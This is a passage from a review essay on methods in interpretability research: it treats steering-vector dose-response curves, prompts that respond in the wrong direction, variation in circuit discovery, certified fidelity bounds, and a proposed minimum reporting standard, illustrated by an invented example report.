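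Pharmacologists similarly distinguish graded curves, which show the size of one individual's response, from quantal curves, which count the individuals who respond. Pinto's curves are quantal, because the models always chose the most probable next token and so each request gave a single yes-or-no result at each dose. The steepness of such a curve mostly reflects how much the switching dose varies between requests. A shift in its midpoint could mean that every request switched at a slightly lower dose or that a few switched at a much lower one.

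### Prompts that respond in the opposite direction

In 2024, Tan and colleagues measured the steerability of Llama-2-7b-Chat and Qwen-1.5-14b-Chat separately for each question in 40 multiple-choice datasets, mostly about a model's personality and attitudes. Slopes varied widely within every dataset. Some datasets had two distinct clusters of questions, and in some of these one cluster had a negative slope, so a higher dose made the intended answer less likely. Tan and colleagues called such questions anti-steerable and found that they made up nearly half of several datasets.

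Part of the variation came from the answer format. Some vectors worked better when the intended answer was B rather than A, or "Yes" rather than "No", even though Tan and colleagues had balanced the options when building the vectors. In other datasets these factors explained little, and most of the variation remained unexplained.

Braun (2026), in *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models*, studied 36 such datasets with the same Llama model. Braun built each vector from 250 pairs of examples and tested it on 500 other questions. At a coefficient of 1, steering moved the logit difference the wrong way on about a third of all questions. This share ranged from 3% to 50% across datasets, and was still 9.5% to 22.5% in the six most steerable ones.

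Braun counts any movement in the wrong direction, however small, so a vector with no real effect on the behaviour would also score about 50%. The reversals in the most steerable datasets are more informative, because those vectors clearly worked on average. Such reversals are easy to miss in an average. If steering raises the logit difference by 3 on two-thirds of the questions and lowers it by 1.5 on the rest, the mean change is still an increase of 1.5. Raising the dose would improve that mean but probably make the reversed questions worse.

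Across datasets, steering worked better when the vector was built from data in which the differences between paired activations pointed in similar directions and the activations for the two kinds of answer overlapped less along the vector. Braun concludes that steering is unreliable when a single direction approximates the behaviour poorly. The evidence is correlational and comes from one layer of one model.

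Better training examples did not solve the problem. Braun built vectors from seven kinds of prompt, including some with explicit instructions and worked examples. The share of questions that responded in the wrong direction ranged from 29% to 43%, and no kind of prompt was consistently best. Vectors for the same behaviour sometimes pointed in very different directions, with cosine similarities as low as 0.07, yet they tended to work on the same datasets. Their effects on individual questions were much less similar, and for some pairs of vectors the correlation was negative. Whether a question responds in the wrong direction therefore depends on the vector as well as the question.

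Gao, Zhang and colleagues (2026) offer a geometric explanation in *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering*. For each prompt, the ideal direction leads from the current activation to one that expresses the target concept fluently. A steering vector averaged over many examples deviates from that direction. The deviation can help if it contains more of the target concept, or hinder if other concepts dominate it. They argue that an experimenter can estimate the size of the deviation but not whether it will help or hinder, because different mixtures of concepts can produce the same vector.

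This fits Braun's finding that different vectors fail on different questions. Even so, Fan and colleagues could partly predict whether steering would succeed on a single prompt from the model's activations over the first few steered tokens. Their classifier uses the model's reaction to the steering, which provides more information than the vector's geometry. They also found that the range of working strengths varied more between concepts than between prompts.

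Adapting the dose to the prompt can help when prompts switch at different strengths. *Probabilistic Concept-Aware Steering for Trustworthy LLM Inference* (2026) builds a concept vector for each prompt and uses that vector's similarity to the general steering vector to decide which strengths to try. The method is partly intended to reduce reversed cases. But if a prompt's response falls steadily as the dose rises, no positive dose will produce the intended change, and the experimenter needs a different vector or the opposite sign.

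### Where the comparison with drugs fails

Unlike a milligram of a drug, which is the same amount in every patient, a steering coefficient has meaning only for the model and vector that define it. In Fan and colleagues' experiments, vectors taken from trained classifiers needed coefficients about 20 times as large as difference-of-averages vectors did in two models. In a third model, the classifier vectors needed coefficients less than a twentieth as large as in the other two. Some of this may reflect the lengths of the vectors, but Pinto's results show that correcting for activation length doesn't produce a universal unit either. Any claim that one model is more sensitive than another therefore depends on the chosen unit, but a ratio of midpoints within one model does not.

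Some of the usual interpretations of the fitted parameters also don't carry over to steering. In pharmacology, a steep curve can suggest that several drug molecules act together on one receptor. In steering, a curve may be steep because of the softmax or because the tested prompts are similar, so steepness alone is weak evidence about mechanism.

Responses to drugs can fall at high doses, and responses to steering do so often enough that experimenters should expect it. The fall can come from collapse or from the peaks in token probability that Taimeskhanov and colleagues describe. For such a curve, the height of the peak and the dose at which it occurs are more informative than an EC50.

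## Standards for comparable and reproducible causal claims

Readers can compare dose-response curves from two laboratories only if both reports state what the experimenters changed, by how much, and how they scored the response. Common practice makes this comparison hard. For example, *Where Steering Signals Come From* (2026) uses a different range of strengths for each method and model, then reports the best accuracy over all layers and strengths. That is a reasonable way to estimate what a method can achieve, but readers can't tell from the best score what dose produced it.

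### What published papers disclose

*Make Mechanistic Interpretability Auditable* (Lan, Oozeer et al., 2026) describes two peer-reviewed studies that reached contradictory conclusions about the same mechanism. A third study later found that both were partly right but could not be compared because their experimental methods differed.

In *Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, Lin and Liu (2026) checked whether ten papers on circuits, sparse autoencoders and related methods disclosed their identification assumptions, the conditions that must hold before a measurement supports a causal claim. For example, suppose that patching ten attention heads restores the right answer. To conclude that these heads are the model's circuit for the task, a researcher must assume that the heads cover every route the information takes, that the patch did not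 open a dormant route, and that the chosen metric captures the behaviour.

| Question | Result in ten papers |
|---|---|
| Does the abstract make a causal claim and name its basis? | None did both; two made an explicit claim without a basis, and eight implied one |
| Does the main text state the assumptions? | None had a section for them; six discussed them in part, and four did not state them |
| Does the paper test an assumption? | None did so fully; three had a partial sensitivity analysis |
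| Does a validation score stand in for the assumptions? | Yes in five, partly in three, no in two |

One validation score is the share of the model's behaviour that a circuit reproduces by itself. The two papers that kept such scores separate from assumptions were both written to expose weaknesses in the scores.

Lin and Liu chose the ten papers by hand, and one person coded them, so the counts show that the gap exists but not how common it is. They also had two people code 30 papers. These coders found no dedicated section in any of them, and found that between 19 and 26 substituted a validation score, depending on how disagreements were settled. But they read only abstracts and basic details such as the title and venue, so they could not have seen a section in the main text, and finding none adds little evidence.

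*Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (Joshi, Mueller and colleagues, 2026) compares the wording of 186 claims in 50 papers with the evidence behind them. It distinguishes associations, effects of interventions, and counterfactuals about what would have happened on a particular input. Roughly half of the claims could be read as stronger than their evidence. The paper calls these potential gaps because a verb such as "encodes" may be a convention of the field rather than a deliberate causal claim.

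### How much the analysis choices matter

Even fully disclosed methods can give conflicting results. Mahale (2026), in *Explanation Multiplicity*, searched for the name-copying circuit in GPT-2 small with 15,840 combinations of settings, all taken from published code. A fixed program turned each circuit into a short statement of the kind a company might file under the EU's AI Act, giving the layers that dominate and whether the circuit is small or widely distributed. The flip rate is the chance that two randomly chosen combinations yield different statements:

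F = 1 − Σ n_c(n_c − 1) / (N(N − 1)),

where n_c is the number of combinations that yield statement c and N is the total. It came to 0.73. The most common statement, with 41% of the total, attributed the behaviour to a distributed circuit in early layers. The next, with 28%, attributed it to a sparse circuit in late layers.

| Choice held fixed | Flip rate | Reduction |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.73 | – |
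| Evaluation metric | 0.59 | 0.14 |
| Ablation method | 0.70 | 0.03 |
| Discovery objective | 0.70 | 0.03 |
| Size threshold | 0.71 | 0.02 |
| Corrupted prompts | 0.71 | 0.02 |
| Prompt template | 0.72 | 0.01 |
| Random seed | 0.73 | under 0.01 |

Agreeing on a metric would thus help more than agreeing on anything else in the table, but most of the disagreement would remain.

Much of that disagreement comes from circuit size, which ranged from 10 to 10,000 connections. Comparing circuits across that range is like comparing different doses. When Mahale compared only circuits of equal size, the flip rate fell to 0.27, against 0.42 for random circuits. Even 0.27 understates the disagreement among smaller circuits, because every circuit with 5,000 or more connections produced the same statement. Among smaller circuits of equal size, the rate was between 0.34 and 0.58.

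The study covers one small model and one task. Over half of the combinations produced no circuit that met the size rule, and one of the four metrics accounted for 52% of those that did. The exact rate therefore depends on these choices, but the instability among circuits of equal size is hard to dismiss.

### What a certified score guarantees

Sampling error is a separate problem. An ordinary 95% confidence interval is valid only if researchers fix the number of tests in advance, but they often check results as they arrive and stop when the answer looks clear. *Certified Interventional Fidelity* (Asiaee, 2026) provides intervals that stay valid however often researchers check.

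The method applies to any score between 0 and 1, averaged over a stated population of inputs and a stated population of interventions. After n tests, the simplest interval is

average ± √(ln(2/δₙ) / 2n), with δₙ = 6δ / (π²n²),

where δ is the permitted probability of error. The δₙ for all possible values of n add up to δ, so the chance that the interval ever misses the true average is at most δ. With δ = 0.05 and 1,000 tests, the margin is 9.5 percentage points, compared with 4.3 for the equivalent interval with a fixed number of tests. A version that adapts to the variation in the scores is much narrower. For a 13-head circuit in GPT-2 small, it took 102 tests instead of 1,875 to establish that patching recovered at least 90% of the behaviour on average.

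The guarantee requires inputs drawn independently from the stated population. A researcher who concentrates on interventions that seem likely to fail must reweight the average to match the original population. Testing many candidates also requires a correction. For a curve with seven doses, a simple correction allows each interval an error probability of 0.05/7, so that all seven hold together with 95% confidence.

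Keeping the score between 0 and 1 can hide recovery above 100%, which can be a warning sign. Asiaee counts any such recovery as 100%, so if a patch recovers 150% of the behaviour on half the prompts and 50% on the rest, the reported average is 75%.

A certified score also applies only to the intervention strength tested. Asiaee reduced a layer of an image classifier from 512 units to 256, then swapped unit values between images in both networks. The reduced network agreed with the original in 99% of tests when each retained unit had a 10% chance of being swapped, but in 69% when the chance was 50%. Asiaee acknowledges that the method makes the estimate reliable but does not show that the explanation captures the model's causal structure.

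### A minimum report

Biologists faced a similar problem with microarrays, which measure the activity of thousands of genes at once, and agreed on a minimum set of details to report for every microarray experiment. Lan and colleagues cite this as a precedent. For a dose-response experiment on a neural network, the minimum is the information another laboratory needs to repeat the intervention and plot its own results on the same axes.

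The report should give the layer and the exact point in the computation where the intervention acts, along with the results of testing the hook at zero and nonzero doses. *When Built-in Thinking Helps and Hurts* (2026) states that any patches to single heads act on a slice of the attention output after the projection. Huang found that this placement mixes all the heads together, a problem readers can spot only because the paper discloses the placement. *In-Context Learning Amplifies a Latent Symbolic Circuit* (2026) specifies that it patches each head before the projection.

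A report should state the operator, meaning the exact intervention performed. "We patched the head" is too vague because restoring a component and corrupting it measure different quantities, as Vaidyanathan and colleagues showed. The report should also distinguish real interventions from gradient estimates of their effects. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) describes a GPT-2 head that ranks 7th of 144 by actual patching but 27th by the usual gradient estimate.

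To convert a coefficient into a relative strength, readers need the vector's length, the average activation length and the tokens used to compute that average. Researchers should also measure how much the activations change, because *What Would Falsify It?* found that interventions along vectors of equal length did not always change them by the same amount.

Steering both the prompt and the reply is a larger dose than steering the reply alone, even at the same coefficient.

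**Dose grid.** Pinto's rule of at least five doses, spanning at least a fourfold range and both sides of the midpoint, is a sensible minimum. Ablation can also use a grid if the experimenter moves the activation only part of the way to its replacement value. Experimenters should fix the grid beforehand and report all of it. *What Would Falsify It?* does not keep raising the strength until the text changes, because that would be searching for a favourable result. A fixed grid avoids this search while still allowing more than one dose.

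The choice of response measure can by itself create an apparent threshold. Matched controls show how much of the effect any similar intervention would produce. Coherence and off-target effects need curves over the same doses as the response, because a measurement at one dose can miss where coherence starts to fall or off-target effects begin.

Choosing the layer and dose on one set of prompts and testing on a held-out set keeps lucky choices from inflating the measured effect. Researchers should also fix the curve formula, intervals and exclusion rules before they know the results, and check that the code applies them. Pinto found that the code had never applied one preregistered rule, which required the steering vector to beat random directions.

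**Model revision and numerical precision.** Computers round numbers, and the rounding can depend on how many inputs they process together (the batch size). *Same Probe, Different Numbers* (Khatri, 2026) changed only the batch size in three models running in bfloat16, a common 16-bit format. Activations typically moved by 0.5% to 1.3% of their length, and by the 20th generated token, the two runs had different tokens for 25% of the inputs. With 32-bit numbers, no tokens differed. An intervention with a relative strength of 0.01 in bfloat16 is therefore about as large as the rounding noise, though the noise has no consistent direction. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* (2025) found that outputs also vary with the type and number of processors. Careful records can prevent much of this variation between runs. Huang saved the seeds, software versions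 and settings, and repeat runs reproduced every result file exactly, apart from the timestamp.

### An invented report

Suppose an experimenter steers a 32-layer chat model towards formal language.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Model and precision | Exact revision of the weights; bfloat16; batches of 16; one processor type |
| Site and hook | Residual stream after layer 14; logits unchanged at dose 0; measured change equals αv, within rounding, at α = 2.5 |
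| Operator | h becomes h + αv |
| Direction and length | Difference of averages over 400 text pairs; original length 3.2, rescaled to 1 |
| Reference norm | 25, the average over unsteered generated tokens |
| Positions and duration | Every generated token, up to 200; no prompt tokens |
| Dose grid | α = 0, 1.25, 2.5, 3.75, 5, 7.5, 10 |
| Response | Share of replies a judge model rates as formal; people check 20 replies per dose |
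| Controls | 20 random and 20 label-shuffled directions of length 1, at every nonzero dose |
| Side effects | Share of coherent replies; accuracy on 1,000 knowledge questions |
| Inputs | 200 prompts to choose the layer; 300 others for the results |
| Analysis fixed beforehand | Hill curve; 95% intervals from resampling prompts; exclude doses with under 90% coherent replies |

Dividing each coefficient by 25 gives the relative strength η.

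| η | Formal replies | Highest of 20 shuffled directions | Coherent replies | Knowledge score (change in points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10% | – | 99% | 0 |
| 0.05 | 13% | 12% | 99% | 0 |
| 0.10 | 29% | 17% | 98% | 0 |
| 0.15 | 49% | 25% | 97% | −1 |
| 0.20 | 62% | 33% | 95% | −2 |
| 0.30 | 74% | 41% | 91% | −5 |
| 0.40 | 41% | 35% | 55% | −19 |

The exclusion rule removes the last dose, where the text has collapsed. The fitted curve then has a midpoint of 0.14 and an upper limit of 80%. Five nonzero doses remain, over a sixfold range, so the grid still meets Pinto's rule. A grid that started with only five nonzero doses would have failed the rule after losing one. The excluded dose still belongs in the table because it shows roughly where the usable range ends.

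### Matching claims to evidence

The same experiment can support one claim and leave another untested.

| Claim | Evidence needed |
|---|---|
| The intervention has an effect | A tested hook and a difference from baseline and random controls on held-out inputs; one dose can be enough |
| The effect is specific | A larger effect than controls built from the same data with the labels shuffled, and small changes in other behaviours that the intervention could plausibly affect |
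| One feature is stronger than another | Full curves on the same prompts and in the same unit, with potency, maximum effect and side effects compared separately |
| The model naturally uses the feature | Evidence that the feature varies with the behaviour on ordinary inputs, that changing it within its natural range changes the behaviour, and that the effect passes pathway tests |

The invented results support the claim that the vector makes replies more formal. They also give some support for specificity, since the vector increases formality more than all 20 shuffled directions at every dose. At any one dose, that would happen by chance about once in 21 times. Knowledge questions are a weak test of side effects here. A better test would check whether the vector also makes replies longer or less friendly.

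*Evaluating the Semantic Specificity of Representation Steering in Language Models* (Yuan and Vlachos, 2026) shows why the choice of side-effect test matters. The one-billion-parameter Llama model they tested never recognised a contradiction between two statements. A steering vector seemed to fix this completely when they applied it only to the types of question the model got wrong. But when they applied it to questions where the right answer was "entailment", accuracy fell from 99.6% to 40.4%. The vector was mostly pushing the model towards the word "contradiction". A trivia test would have missed this because "contradiction" is never an answer there.

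*What Would Falsify It?* also shows why a random-direction control is not enough. The paper tests whether a model uses a misleading hint when it explains an answer that the hint changed. In the most promising case, steering along a direction for the hint had a clearly larger effect than steering along a random direction matched to the activations. But a direction fitted with scrambled hint labels reproduced 61% to 76% of that effect. Without this second control, the result would have looked like evidence that the explanation depended on the hint's content.

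Steering alone, at any dose, is not enough to show that a model naturally uses a feature. Joshi and colleagues describe a successful steering vector as a handle for controlling behaviour, which need not correspond to a variable the model uses. If removing a feature makes the behaviour disappear, that is better evidence, but another part of the network may be able to produce the same behaviour on other inputs.

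Negative claims also need care. A flat dose-response curve shows only that intervening on one direction, at one site and over one range of doses, did not change one measure, so the model may still have the feature.

### Objections

These standards can require a lot of computation. In the invented experiment, the steering vector requires 2,100 replies, but 40 control directions at six doses require 72,000. Researchers can reduce this by testing the controls on fewer prompts or by measuring probabilities instead of generating text. Huang obtained thousands of control sets without new measurements by recombining the effects of heads already tested, and the main analysis took 199 seconds on an ordinary processor. Larger models will need far more computation, so it is reasonable to ask for full curves only when a claim depends on comparing strengths.

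AI can also automate more of this research. *Mechanist* (Wang, Fang et al., 2026) describes a system of AI agents that design, run and check interpretability experiments, and tests its reliability by having it reproduce 16 papers. Automation makes full dose grids more practical, but it also makes it easier to try hundreds of analyses and publish the best, which strengthens the case for setting the rules beforehand.

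Another worry is that the field is too young for standards. Lan and colleagues partly share it, warning that early rules could lock in poor assumptions and that passing a checklist can create a false sense of rigour. They propose minimal guidelines that researchers can keep revising. Requiring a laboratory to state its ablation method is much less restrictive than requiring everyone to use the same one. Mahale's results also suggest that imposing one method would be premature, because it could hide disagreement without resolving it.

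A clean dose-response curve does not identify a mechanism. This is the most serious objection to a reporting standard, and it limits what such a standard can achieve. In the small network built by Grant and colleagues, more doses and narrower intervals would have described the rise in output more precisely without revealing the hidden pathway behind it.

How much evidence a study needs about the causal pathway depends on its purpose. Supporters of a pragmatic approach to interpretability judge methods by their success on well-chosen tasks. Joshi and colleagues reply that success on the tested prompts may not carry over to new ones unless the evidence rules out other explanations. A dose-response curve measured on the prompts a model will face may be enough for someone who only wants to control the model, but a claim about how the model produces the behaviour also needs evidence about the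 pathway.
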